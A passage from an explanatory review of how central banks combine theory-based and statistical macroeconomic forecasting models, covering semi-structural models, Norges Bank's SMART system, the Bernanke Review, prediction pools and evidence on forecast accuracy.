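Statistical models do well over the first two quarters largely because they can use more information. *A SMARTer way to forecast* (Bowe, Friis and colleagues, 2023) describes the limits of NEMO, the DSGE model of Norway's central bank, Norges Bank. NEMO has a limited number of variables, all quarterly, so it cannot directly use a survey from last week. Several of the official series also arrive late and with large measurement errors.

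Fresh data soon lose their value, though. In the autoregression from the first section, one fast quarter has practically no effect on the forecast for a year later. Forecasts that far ahead depend on the average that growth returns to, and on how interest rates, taxes and energy prices affect the return. Those are questions of cause and effect. The committee also has to ask what would happen if it set a different interest rate, which a VAR can't answer without causal assumptions. The division fits Del Negro and Schorfheide's finding that longer forecasts did best with more weight on theory. But the longer horizon here is only three years, while AI might change growth over decades.

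### Semi-structural models

Most central banks in the European Union forecast the later quarters with a semi-structural model, which combines theory-based long-run relations with short-run equations fitted freely to data. *The ESCB forecasting models*, by Angelini, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, surveyed the European Central Bank (ECB) and 23 national central banks in the first half of 2024. Eighteen of these 24 institutions build their main forecast with a semi-structural model, and only four, including the Swedish and Czech central banks, use a DSGE model.

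The typical building block of a semi-structural model is an error-correction equation. Here is one for household consumption, with invented numbers:

$$\Delta c_t = 0.35 + 0.3\,\Delta y_t - 0.1\,(c_{t-1} - y_{t-1} - k) + a_t$$

$c_t$ and $y_t$ are the logarithms of consumption and household income, multiplied by 100 so that their quarterly changes, $\Delta c_t$ and $\Delta y_t$, are roughly percentages. The bracket comes from theory. Households can't let their spending outgrow their income for ever, so consumption should settle at a stable share of income, which $k$ represents. The 0.3 and 0.1 come from the data and describe how quickly households adjust. The last term, $a_t$, is zero unless a forecaster changes it.

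Suppose income grows by 0.5% a quarter. If consumption is at its normal share of income, it also grows by 0.5%. If it starts 2% too high, it grows by only 0.3%, and the excess shrinks to 1.8%. A tenth of the remaining excess disappears each quarter, or about a third in a year. A DSGE model would derive this speed from the household's decision problem, and a VAR that uses only changes would leave out this correction. Del Negro and colleagues included similar correction terms in their VAR.

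Forecasters can also add judgement through the equation. If a survey suggests that households have become cautious, they can set $a_t$ to −0.2, which lowers consumption growth from 0.3% to 0.1%. This is called add-factoring. Consumption falls further if weaker spending reduces income elsewhere in the model. Alternatively, forecasters can overwrite consumption with a fixed path for a few quarters, so that it no longer responds to income. Angelini and colleagues found that 14 institutions use add-factors to bring in short-term forecasts and the results of specialised models, 13 fix variables in advance, and several do both.

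At the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, specialists separately forecast house prices, wages, inflation, public finances and the economy's productive capacity. A coordinating team enters these forecasts in the main model through terms like $a_t$, checks what they imply for everything else, and sends the results back to the specialists. They repeat this until the forecasts are consistent. The team then compares the outcome with forecasts from a DSGE model and several VARs.

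The Banque de France's main model determines almost 590 variables and takes another 470 from outside. Its treatment of expectations is partly statistical. When staff use it for forecasting, the households and firms in the model predict the future with a small VAR. For policy simulations, staff can switch to a version in which people correctly anticipate the future. This is a practical response to Lucas's critique, because staff can assume that people extrapolate when policy follows its usual pattern and look ahead when the question is about a change in policy.

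Many of the other models in the survey are purely backward-looking, so Lucas's objection applies to their short-run coefficients. Their long-run relations can also fail. If households permanently save more, so that consumption settles 2% lower relative to income, the equation above will still treat the old share as normal. It will forecast growth of 0.7% a quarter when actual growth is 0.5%, and will repeat this error every quarter until someone re-estimates $k$. Some of the surveyed banks re-estimate their main models every year or even every quarter, but the French, Greek and Slovak central banks do so only about every four or five years, or after significant structural changes.

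### Averaging by formula in Norway

Norges Bank automates part of its forecasting with a system called SMART, which Bowe and colleagues describe. It holds about 500 statistical models for inflation and 600 for GDP, sorted into groups such as small VARs and factor models. At each stage, the system drops the weaker models and averages the rest, giving more weight to those with smaller recent errors. It can update the combined forecast every day without anyone having to pick a preferred model.

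NEMO is not in the average, so the formula is never used to choose between theory and statistics. SMART's forecasts, adjusted by specialists, provide the starting quarters for NEMO, which produces most of the published forecasts. In *A Smarter way to forecast*, Robstad gives examples of such adjustments to SMART's inflation forecast, including a comparison of its food-price forecast with a survey of food prices. Staff then use SMART again to check NEMO's forecasts for later quarters. If the two models' forecasts differ, people have to resolve the difference.

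SMART's weights also change with the forecast horizon. For inflation a quarter or two ahead, most of the weight goes to models of inflation alone, factor models and small VARs. Further ahead, it shifts to larger VARs and to equations based on simple economic relations, such as the link between inflation and spare capacity. Bowe and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more structural models do better in the longer run. But none of these is a DSGE model, so the weights are not evidence of an advantage for full-scale theory. Many of the models that gain weight also use Norges Bank's own published forecasts for other variables as inputs. Some of their accuracy may therefore come from NEMO and staff judgement, which would make them a less independent check on NEMO than they appear.

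### Tilting a statistical forecast towards a theory

Averaging requires a complete forecast from every model, but sometimes theory offers only a single condition, for example that inflation should average 2% three years from now because the central bank will bring it there. Entropic tilting changes a statistical forecast just enough to satisfy such a condition. *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy* (Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman, 2005) set out the method for forecasters.

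The forecaster starts with a large number $N$ of simulated futures from a VAR, all equally likely. Let $x_i$ be the value of the variable of interest in future $i$, and $m$ the average that theory requires. The forecaster keeps the simulated futures but gives them new probabilities $w_i$, which add up to one and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \ln(N w_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i = m.$$

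The first sum is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from equal ones. It is zero if nothing changes. The solution has a simple form,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\gamma x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma x_j}},$$

where the forecaster chooses the single number $\gamma$ so that the condition holds.

If a VAR simulates three equally likely futures, with growth of 1%, 2% and 3%, the average forecast is 2%. If theory requires an average of 1.5%, the new probabilities are about 62%, 27% and 12%, because these give that average while staying as close as possible to the original probabilities. Many other sets also average 1.5%, such as 75% on the first future and 25% on the third, but they depart further from the original. Each simulated future also contains values for inflation, interest rates and any other variable in the VAR. If growth of 1% tends to come with low inflation, the inflation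 forecast falls as well, even though the theory sets no requirement for inflation.

A DSGE-VAR uses theory to change a model's coefficients before it makes a forecast. Tilting changes only the forecast, so it works with any model that can produce simulations, and the condition can come from another forecaster instead of a theory. However, the side effects on other variables depend entirely on past correlations. Tilting also can't reach outcomes that the statistical model doesn't generate. For example, ten thousand draws from a bell curve centred on 2% growth, with a standard deviation of 2 points, will probably include none as high as 10%, in which case no reweighting could produce an average of 10%. Even if a few draws are that high, the tilted forecast will depend almost entirely on them.

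### Why keep several models?

A 2003 report on modelling at the Bank of England by the econometrician Adrian Pagan described a trade-off between theoretical and empirical coherence. A theoretically coherent model derives its equations from a consistent account of how people behave, while an empirically coherent model matches the patterns in the data. DSGE models lie towards the theoretical end and VARs towards the empirical end, with hybrids in between. Among the best models that can be built with a given state of knowledge, those with more of one quality have less of the other, though a badly built model may be worse on both.

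The trade-off justifies a suite of models if the bank uses them for different purposes. A committee that must explain its decisions needs a consistent story, while one that wants to know this quarter's inflation mainly needs a good fit. But the trade-off doesn't by itself show that several models forecast better than one. *Short-term forecasting of GDP and inflation in real time* (Aastveit, Gerdrup and Jore, 2011), which describes SMART's predecessor, makes that case differently. It argues that combining models is a hedge against picking one that is about to fail, because forecasters don't know which relations in the economy will shift next.

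Using many models protects less against error when the models share inputs. If every model in a suite takes the path of energy prices from the futures market, they will all be wrong when that path is wrong, as happened after February 2026. Large suites also take a lot of staff time to run. Bernanke found that Bank of England staff spent so much time putting the pieces together, partly because they had to move results between models by hand, that they had too little time left to maintain the models.

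### Judgement and the credit for a good forecast

Judgement makes it hard to tell which model made a forecast accurate. If a published forecast turns out well, the reason might be COMPASS, a wage model that staff used to correct COMPASS, or a committee member who overruled both. Angelini and colleagues report that none of the institutions they surveyed runs a purely model-based forecast. It is also unclear what counts as judgement. When ECB staff change the main model's output because a specialised credit model gives a different result, they record the change as expert judgement, although it came from a model. Many banks measure judgement as the part of a forecast revision that new data and new assumptions don't explain. They label this part "other", and it can also include changes to the model.

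Forecasters can partly solve this by also keeping a version without judgement. ECB and national staff are developing a common way to do this for semi-structural models, by agreeing what values terms like $a_t$ should take when nobody intervenes. The Bank of England has reconstructed what COMPASS would have forecast on its own at each date since 2015. It found that the published forecasts were about as accurate overall, and clearly better mainly at short horizons. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the reconstruction uses a version of COMPASS that staff improved after most of those dates. It also does not separate the effect of judgement from that of all the other models.

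Judgement can also conceal a problem with the assumptions. Taylor argues that this happened at the Bank between 2024 and early 2026. The market path for interest rates included a risk premium, so it was higher than the path investors expected. Rates that high would have pushed inflation below the 2% target in the second and third years, but the published forecasts had inflation close to 2%. When staff ran these forecasts back through COMPASS, the model could reproduce them only with a series of favourable demand surprises throughout the period. Forecasters had assumed a recovery in consumption and investment that didn't arrive, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the forecasts missed repeatedly in the same direction. Taylor thought the policy stance implied by the forecasts was too restrictive, so he isn't neutral, but his calculation shows how an adjustment can contain a large unstated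 economic claim.

### The Bernanke Review and its aftermath

In July 2023, after large errors in its inflation forecasts, the Bank commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He found that other central banks had made similarly large errors, and he mainly criticised the Bank's tools and habits. Some key software was out of date, and staff did not adequately test, update or re-estimate many of the models. COMPASS lacked detailed energy and financial sectors and tended to predict that the economy would return to normal too quickly. Staff had stopped using it to estimate the effects of interest rates and kept it mainly as a framework for combining the results of other models with people's judgements.

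Bernanke also criticised what he called incrementalism. Each forecast started from the previous one, with small changes for new data, and old judgements stayed in place unless someone removed them. In the consumption equation, for example, a forecaster could set $a_t$ to −0.2 every quarter after households permanently raise their saving. The consumption forecast would be right, but the model would still contain the wrong long-run relation, and the correction would hide the evidence of a lasting change. Bernanke accepted that gradual adjustment is usually sensible and that judgement has to stay, but he worried that staff rarely went back to ask why a particular correction was still necessary.

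Bernanke made twelve recommendations. The main ones on forecasting were to modernise the software, give staff time to maintain the models, replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS, and regularly trace large errors to their sources. He wanted models in which wages and prices affect each other gradually and people can lose confidence in the inflation target. He also advised the committee to rely less on a single central forecast and more on scenarios, which are forecasts made under different assumptions. He recommended dropping the fan charts, which showed the range of uncertainty around the central forecast. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) records extensive discussion among outside economists of matters the review left out.

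The Bank kept COMPASS but rebuilt parts of it, and in 2025 published a version with an energy sector. By January 2026 it again described COMPASS as the central organising framework for its forecasts. It has also adjusted its estimates of how quickly interest rates take effect, begun to publish technical papers on its models, and released the code it uses to evaluate its forecasts. *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek, 2026) describes another model, which distinguishes between kinds of household and includes housing. In November 2025, staff used it for a scenario of weaker demand. Since then, the Bank's reports have also included alternative paths for interest rates, with the inflation and output that would result from each.

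In April 2026, uncertainty about energy prices was so great that the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. The only recent precedent was May 2020, when it replaced the forecast with a single scenario for the pandemic. Taylor supports the use of scenarios but objects that they can't replace a central forecast, because staff build each one by changing something in a baseline, so any error in the baseline carries over to all of them. In his speech he published the path that the usual assumptions would have given, which fell between the two milder scenarios.

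Scenarios also don't come with probabilities. At the Bank of England's first modelling forum, in July 2025, the economist Domenico Giannone presented a method that compares a set of scenarios with a statistical forecast distribution to estimate how likely each scenario is and check whether together they cover the main risks. The Bank reports that the method would have shown the value of adding a more severe recession to the Federal Reserve's internal scenarios from before the 2008 financial crisis.

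The Bank continues to rebuild its models. In June 2026 Taylor was still asking for a version of COMPASS with a better account of the labour market, and for a new semi-structural model to go with it. In *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*, Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, said he was tempted to answer "never" when people asked when the response to Bernanke would be complete, because he regards it as a continuing process.

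## How much weight should each model get, and should the weights change?

Norges Bank uses a formula to average its statistical models, but staff reconcile the result with the DSGE model themselves. A prediction pool can include both kinds of model in one formula. It is a weighted average of several models' probability forecasts:

$$p(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i(y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1,$$

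where $p_i(y)$ is the probability density that model $i$ gives to the outcome $y$, and $w_i$ is the model's weight. The formula needs only the forecasts, so it doesn't matter how the forecasters produced them. As Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, point out, a forecast in the pool could even be pure judgement, provided that it is a complete distribution and uses only information available at the time.

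### One outcome and two models

Suppose a statistical model forecasts growth of 2% next year, while a structural model that includes a credit squeeze forecasts 0%. Each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With equal weights, the pool is centred on 1% and has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. It is wider than either forecast because it includes the disagreement between the models. Averaging only the two point forecasts would also give 1%, but would not show that disagreement.

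Growth then turns out to be −0.5%. The statistical model gave this outcome a density of 0.018 and the structural model 0.352. The pool's log score depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight on the structural model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −4.04 | −2.98 | −1.69 | −1.14 | −1.04 |

If a model turns out to be right, the first tenth of the weight it gets raises the score by more than a point, and the last tenth raises it by only 0.1. Leaving that model out therefore lowers the score a lot, but once it is included, its exact weight makes much less difference.

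With only one outcome, the best weight in hindsight is always 100% on one of the models. Suppose that growth the following year is 2%, and that the statistical model gave this outcome a density of 0.399 and the structural model gave it 0.054. Over the two years, the best weight on the structural model is 55%, which gives a total score of −3.17. The structural model alone scores −3.96 and the statistical model alone −4.96. Equal weights also score −3.17 to two decimals, so calculating the optimal weight gains almost nothing in this example.

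### Three rules for the weights

Equal weights require no past data. Bayesian model averaging instead treats each weight as the probability that a model is the true one, and updates it after every outcome. With two models,

$$w_t = \frac{w_{t-1}\,p_1(y_t)}{w_{t-1}\,p_1(y_t) + (1-w_{t-1})\,p_2(y_t)}.$$

If the structural model in the example starts at 50%, its weight rises to 95% after the first year and falls to 73% after the second. If growth kept alternating between −0.5% and 2%, with the same two forecasts each year, the weight would reach 99.995% after twenty years, even though the statistical model would have been far better in ten of them. The formula assumes that exactly one model is true, so even a small average advantage eventually pushes a model's weight close to 100%.

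An optimal pool drops that assumption. Geweke and Amisano choose the weights that would have given the pool the highest total log score so far:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i(y_t)\right).$$

In the alternating example, the optimal weight stays at 55% however long the pattern continues. If one of the models were true, the optimal pool would also eventually put all its weight on that model. When all of them are wrong, several usually keep positive weights, sometimes including one that scores clearly worse on its own. A mediocre model can be valuable if it does well when the others do badly, much like a share in a diversified portfolio. A model's pool weight is therefore not the probability that it is right, because the weight also depends on the other models and can fall to zero when the forecaster removes one of them.

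Bayesian averaging is still better than picking one model. Steel (2019) warns in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* that relying on a single model leads to overconfident forecasts. He cites research on why some countries are richer than others. Influential studies that considered few alternatives credited institutions alone, or mainly trade, while later studies that averaged over many models found that geography, trade and institutions all mattered. But Steel warns that the weights are sensitive to the priors on each model's parameters, and that more data do not fix this. The same problem arose earlier in comparisons of DSGE models with loosely specified VARs.

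### Pooling a DSGE model, a VAR and a factor model

*Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2012) compared the three rules on US data. It pooled the Smets-Wouters DSGE model, a VAR with a Minnesota prior, and a dynamic factor model. The factor model also used five series that the others lacked, including stock returns and unemployment. Each model forecast the seven Smets-Wouters variables one quarter ahead, for 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011. Each forecast used parameters and weights based only on earlier quarters, but the data were the revised figures available in February 2012.

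The table gives total log scores, so higher (less negative) is better. In each row, the optimal pool and Bayesian averaging start the period with equal weights and update them every quarter.

| Period | Factor model | DSGE | VAR | Equal weights | Optimal pool | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–2011 | −1083.9 | −1097.0 | −1122.4 | −1036.7 | −1043.4 | −1085.0 |
| 1966–84 | −540.7 | −559.7 | −609.1 | −526.1 | −530.0 | −541.8 |
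| 1985–2007 | −438.0 | −436.6 | −410.9 | −411.4 | −407.6 | −412.0 |
| 2008–11 | −105.2 | −100.8 | −102.5 | −99.3 | −104.7 | −101.7 |

Over the whole period, equal weights beat the best single model, the factor model, by 47 points. On average over the 184 quarters, the pool gave the actual outcomes a density about 29% higher than the factor model did. Bayesian averaging gave the factor model more than 99% of the weight from early 1972 and scored slightly worse than that model alone. By the end of 1984 the factor model led the VAR by 68 points, so the VAR's 27-point advantage over the next 23 years was too small to shift the weights.

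The optimal pool scored slightly lower than equal weights. The best constant weights in hindsight were 32% on the factor model, 30% on the DSGE model and 38% on the VAR, and they would have scored only 0.1 points more than equal weights. There was almost nothing to gain from estimating the weights, and re-estimating them every quarter added noise. That result partly reflects the choice of models. Amisano and Geweke note that all three had already proved themselves in practice, so none was weak enough to exclude.

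The theory-based DSGE model improved the equally weighted pool, which would have scored 12 points lower without it. Removing the VAR would have lowered the score by about the same amount, and removing the factor model would have lowered it by 32 points. The factor model helped most because it usually did best in quarters whose outcomes all three models had given very low probability. The VAR did best in ordinary quarters. The DSGE model's contribution varied over time, and in 1985–2007 the pool would have scored 1.5 points higher without it.

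Pooling can't do much about surprises that the models share. The three models' quarterly scores had correlations above 0.9, largely because they all did badly in the same extreme quarters. Amisano and Geweke's tests also showed that extreme outcomes occurred more often than each model's distributions implied. One remedy is to let each forecast reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters. On average, this improved the individual models by 75 points over forecasts that treated the parameters as known, slightly more than the average model gained from pooling. The published version, Amisano and Geweke (2017), recommends both pooling and accounting for parameter uncertainty.

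### When do unequal weights help?

According to a result by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, equal weights are exactly optimal if all the models are equally accurate and every pair of forecasts has the same correlation. The further a set of models is from meeting those conditions, the more a forecaster can gain by basing the weights on past performance. In *The Accuracy of Short-Term Forecast Combinations*, Granziera, Luu and St-Amant (2013) found both situations in a suite of eleven models, mostly statistical, that the Bank of Canada had used to forecast quarterly GDP growth. They combined the models' forecasts and tested them on 25 quarters from 2005 to 2011.

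Four quarters ahead, the longest horizon, the models all forecast close to average growth and had similar errors. A simple average of their forecasts had a typical error (RMSE) of 2.9 percentage points at an annual rate, compared with 3.1 for whichever model had been most accurate so far and 3.9 for an autoregression. Just before the official figure came out, the models' errors ranged from 0.7 to 2.8 points because only some used nearly complete monthly data. At that stage, weights based on past accuracy reduced the error by up to 40% compared with equal weights, but an autoregression in monthly GDP had a smaller error (0.68) than the best combination (0.78).

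The method for turning past performance into weights also matters. Granziera and colleagues got robust results by weighting each model by the inverse of its past RMSE, so that two models with errors of 2 and 3 points, for example, would get weights of 60% and 40%. Estimating the weights by regressing past outcomes on the forecasts should work better in theory, because it also accounts for how the models' errors move together. But with so few quarters of data, the estimated weights were unreliable. When some were allowed to be negative, the errors at longer horizons were as much as 14% larger than those of a simple average. Requiring the weights to be positive and add up to one removed much of this disadvantage. A forecaster at the time would probably have gained less from combining models than these tests suggest, because the tests used revised data and the best combination at each horizon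 is known only in hindsight.

For the euro area, Čapek, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic forecasting in the euro area using predictive combinations of DSGE models*, pooled forecasts for 1990–2018 from six DSGE models of very different sizes. Equal weights did poorly here. For growth, inflation and the interest rate together, one quarter ahead, they beat the Smets-Wouters model by 0.09 log points per quarter, while an optimal pool beat it by 0.33. Equal weights gave a third of the total to two models that were clearly worse than the Smets-Wouters model at that horizon. The best single model, a small one with a changing inflation target, beat the Smets-Wouters model by 0.34, about as much as the optimal pool did.

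Unlike the US pool, this optimal pool usually put nearly all its weight on one model at a time and switched between them, so it was closer to model selection than to averaging. One reason may be that the models were similar, since Amisano and Geweke expected combinations to work best when the models differ. Another may be that Čapek and colleagues gave each past score 5% less weight for every quarter of age, which helps the pool adapt but reduces the effective record to about twenty quarters.

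Bayesian predictive synthesis, a more flexible method, did much better a year ahead. It uses the models' forecasts as inputs to a regression whose coefficients drift over time and need not be positive or add up to one. It beat the Smets-Wouters model by 0.67 log points per forecast for the three variables together, compared with 0.45 for the optimal pool. But for GDP growth alone, no combination was noticeably better than the Smets-Wouters model a year ahead. Čapek and colleagues concluded that no method works best for every variable, horizon and period.

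### Weights that drift

Discounting old scores is a simple way to let weights change, but the forecaster has to decide how quickly to discount them. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2014), in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, estimate the speed from the data. In the simplest version of their method, the weight $w_t$ follows

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad w_t = \Phi(x_t),$$

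where $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock from a standard normal distribution and $\Phi$, that distribution's cumulative probability function, turns any number into a weight between zero and one. After each outcome, the forecaster updates the probabilities of different weights using Bayes' rule. Without new evidence, the expected weight drifts back towards one half. If $\rho$ is 1 the weight never changes, and the method becomes a pool with constant weights. The data favoured values between about 0.75 and 0.95. At 0.85, roughly half of any departure of $x_t$ from zero remains after a year.

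Del Negro and colleagues applied this to two DSGE models of the US economy, both based on Smets-Wouters. One adds financial frictions. Its banks charge borrowers a premium for the risk of default, and its data include the gap between corporate and government bond yields. The models forecast average output growth and inflation over the next four quarters, from 1992 to 2011, using the figures available at each date. The model with frictions forecast better than the simpler one during the dot-com bust and the 2008 crisis, but worse in calmer years.

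The dynamic pool's weight on the financial model started near 50%, declined in the 1990s, rose from about 1999 and peaked in 2003. It then fell from around 70% to 40% between 2004 and 2006. By the end of 2008, at the height of the crisis, it was back at about 50%, roughly what an equally weighted pool would have given the model. By 2010 it had reached 80%, where it stayed until the data ended in 2011. The large shift therefore took a little over a year and came mostly after the worst of the crisis. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because a forecast of the next four quarters can be scored only when those quarters are over. The outcomes for forecasts made in late 2008 arrived in late 2009.

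Over the 78 forecasts, the dynamic pool's total log score was 1.3 to 2.3 points higher than the score from equal weights, depending on the priors. It was 4.1 to 5.0 points higher than the score from Bayesian averaging and 5.0 to 5.9 points higher than the score from an optimal pool, which assumes constant weights and re-estimates them each quarter. On average, the dynamic pool gave the actual outcome a density 2 to 3% higher than equal weights did, and 7 to 8% higher than the optimal pool did. The gain over equal weights is small compared with the 29% that Amisano and Geweke got from pooling in the first place, although the two studies used different models and horizons.

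Bayesian averaging did well in the crisis, but partly by luck. It had shifted almost all the weight to the financial model by the end of 2002 and mostly kept it there. Del Negro and colleagues repeated the exercise without the latest quarter's interest rates and bond yields. The two models' scores hardly changed, but the weight on the financial model before the crisis was close to zero instead of close to one.

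Liberty Street Economics' *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015), a plain-language account of the dynamic pool by its developers, compares the distribution of weights to water in a tilting bucket. A reader replied that there had been too few "sloshes" to trust any prediction of the next one. The objection is fair because the twenty years of data contained only two periods of financial turmoil, and the 78 forecasts overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 78 independent forecasts would. The same reader noted that when the financial model was more accurate, it was much more accurate, while the simpler model had only a slight advantage in calm years. Even so, the data could not establish which model deserved more weight on average.

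Changing weights can also mean that every model in the pool is missing something. Del Negro and colleagues suggest that their pool approximates a more complex model in which financial frictions matter only in times of stress. The pool could give frictions more weight only because one of its models included them. When the recession began in 2007, most central banks' DSGE models left them out, although economists had already published the necessary theory. No weighting rule could have corrected that omission in a pool containing only those models.

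### When the record is short

All these rules except equal weights need a series of past forecasts scored against outcomes. The forecasts must be for the same variable and horizon, since the best weights for next quarter may be wrong for next year. Such a series is easy to collect with daily data. Geweke and Amisano also pooled models of US share returns over 7,324 trading days, a record that would take 1,831 years to match with quarterly data. They found almost no difference between weights updated as new data arrived and weights chosen in hindsight.

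Short records make estimated weights erratic, which can worsen forecasts. In the early years of Del Negro and colleagues' test, when the two DSGE models had similar scores, the optimal pool's weight on the financial model jumped between 0 and 100%. In Amisano and Geweke's results for 2008–11, the optimal pool started afresh with only 16 quarters of data and scored 5.4 points less than equal weights. It also did worse than the DSGE model or the VAR alone.

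A prior on the weights prevents such jumps, but it then largely determines the weights. In the two-model example, after the first outcome of −0.5%, the best weight on the structural model in hindsight is 100%, and Bayesian model averaging gives it 95%. If the forecaster instead starts by treating every weight between zero and one as equally likely, and averages over them after updating on the outcome, the structural model gets 65%. With that prior, even the most decisive outcome can't raise the weight above two-thirds, and three in a row can't raise it above 80%. Three separate outcomes would take thirty years to observe for forecasts of average growth over a decade.

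Equal weights avoid the estimation problem, but forecasters still have to choose the models. Someone who pools one structural model with three nearly identical VARs gives the statistical models 75% of the weight. Amisano and Geweke faced a mild version of this problem with two variants of their VAR, and kept only one because the forecasts were so alike. They had 184 quarters of forecasts to compare. Without such a record, a forecaster has to judge from the models' assumptions whether they really differ and whether each is good enough to include.

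## Have combined models forecast better than simple statistical ones?

The answer depends on the benchmark. A forecaster who says that a hybrid forecasts well may mean that it beats the theoretical model it is based on, the best statistical model, or a naive forecast such as the historical average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a DSGE model's RMSE for growth is 2.4 points and a hybrid based on it reduces this to 2.0. If an autoregression and the historical average both have an RMSE of 1.9, the hybrid has reduced the DSGE model's error by a sixth but is still slightly less accurate than either simple forecast.

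Comparing models' errors shows which model is more accurate, but even the best one may predict almost none of the actual variation in growth or inflation. Most published tests also evaluate DSGE models on their own, not hybrids. They show whether a theory could improve a statistical forecast, but not how well a particular hybrid would use that theory.

### Hybrids against their own theories

*Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, claims that hybrids always outperform DSGE models. It bases this on Del Negro and Schorfheide's 2004 experiment with the DSGE-VAR and on a 2009 study by Consolo and co-authors, who combined a DSGE model with a VAR that also uses factors from many data series.

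Combining a theoretical model with a statistical one does not always improve its forecasts. Kolasa and his co-authors found that the Smets-Wouters model forecast better alone than in a DSGE-VAR. A DSGE-VAR ought to win this comparison fairly easily, because it nearly reproduces its theory when λ, the weight on the theory, is very large. With the best λ in hindsight, it can hardly do much worse than the theory alone. But the forecaster has to choose λ in advance and may set it too low, or the VAR may approximate the theory badly.

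Beating a structural model also shows little if that model forecasts poorly. Del Negro, Schorfheide, Smets and Wouters found that their DSGE-VAR clearly beat the DSGE model, but the DSGE model was forecasting output growth poorly. For their 2012 review, Del Negro and Schorfheide fitted an autoregression with two lags to matching data. A year ahead, the DSGE model's error for output growth was nearly twice the autoregression's. A hybrid could remove a third of that error and still forecast less accurately than the autoregression.

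### Relative and absolute accuracy

Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested the Smets-Wouters model against a Bayesian VAR with the same seven variables and against the Greenbook, the forecast Federal Reserve Board staff prepared for each policy meeting. They re-estimated both models at 104 Greenbook dates from 1992 to 2004, using only the data available on each date, and compared the forecasts with outcomes up to 2006.

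By RMSE, the DSGE model won. Its errors for output growth and inflation were smaller than both competitors' at every horizon up to two years, except that the staff forecast inflation better at very short horizons. Edge and Gürkaynak then asked how good the winner was. For each method and horizon they estimated

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{y}_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast of the outcome $y_t$. A good forecast has an intercept α of zero and a slope β of one. If the slope is 0.5, a forecast one point higher than usual preceded an outcome only half a point higher on average. The $R^2$ of the regression, the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains, measures absolute accuracy. It is a generous measure, because the regression corrects any bias after the fact.

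The table gives the slopes, with the $R^2$ in brackets.

| | Current quarter | Next quarter | A year after the current quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: DSGE model | 0.45 (0.13) | 0.09 (0.00) | 0.17 (0.01) |
| Inflation: Bayesian VAR | 0.47 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.03) | 0.06 (0.00) |
| Inflation: Fed staff | 0.64 (0.48) | 0.29 (0.08) | −0.01 (0.00) |
| Output growth: DSGE model | 0.37 (0.08) | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.49 (0.07) |
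| Output growth: Bayesian VAR | 0.04 (0.00) | −0.06 (0.00) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Output growth: Fed staff | 0.64 (0.13) | 0.26 (0.01) | −0.42 (0.02) |

Beyond the current quarter, none of the three methods explained as much as 10% of the variation in growth or inflation. They explained much more of the variation in the level of the interest rate, but largely because it moves slowly. For changes in the interest rate after the current quarter, the DSGE model explained between 11% and 20% of the variation.

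Edge and Gürkaynak set out to find how much weight central bankers should give to each kind of forecast. They report, without giving figures, that combining the three did not help much. This is plausible because averaging helps little when the forecasts' errors are highly correlated. If two unbiased forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the RMSE of their average is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times that of either one. Averaging reduces the error by 13% if ρ is 0.5, but by only 2.5% if ρ is 0.9. The correlation is close to one when most of the error comes from events after the forecast date, because every forecaster makes that error. Pooling probability forecasts can still improve them, as it did for Amisano and Geweke, partly because it widens distributions that are too narrow.

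Edge and Gürkaynak also tested a forecast that always predicted each series' actual average over the test period. This constant forecast was about as accurate as the model and staff forecasts, and often more accurate. In a comment published with the paper, Sims objected that nobody in 1992 could have known the average for the following years. He argued that a forecast is poor only if a feasible alternative is better. The DSGE model beat two feasible statistical alternatives, the Bayesian VAR and a no-change forecast, by statistically significant margins for growth and for inflation at most horizons. Sims's objection is fair, but it doesn't change the low $R^2$ values.

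Sims also disagreed with Edge and Gürkaynak about whether such forecasts are useful. Six quarters ahead, the DSGE model's errors for inflation implied a 95% range about 3.6 percentage points wide, which Edge and Gürkaynak considered too wide to help policymakers. Sims replied that policymakers need to know how uncertain the future is. He pointed out that in October 2010 the Swedish central bank published a 90% range of about 4.8 points for the same horizon.

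### Would a correct model have done better?

Edge and Gürkaynak did not conclude that the DSGE model was wrong, because even a perfect model can fail to forecast changes in inflation when a central bank controls it well. If the bank responds to expected inflation above its target by raising interest rates enough to bring the expected rate back down, only surprises, which nobody can forecast, move inflation away from the target. The test period fell within the Great Moderation, the decades of unusually small economic fluctuations that began in the mid-1980s. Christina and David Romer had found that Greenbook inflation forecasts were very accurate up to two years ahead in an earlier sample, when inflation swung widely.

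A crude model in which inflation is a constant plus random noise would also imply that nobody can forecast it. Edge and Gürkaynak therefore argued that forecast accuracy in such a calm period can't distinguish a correct model from a wrong one.

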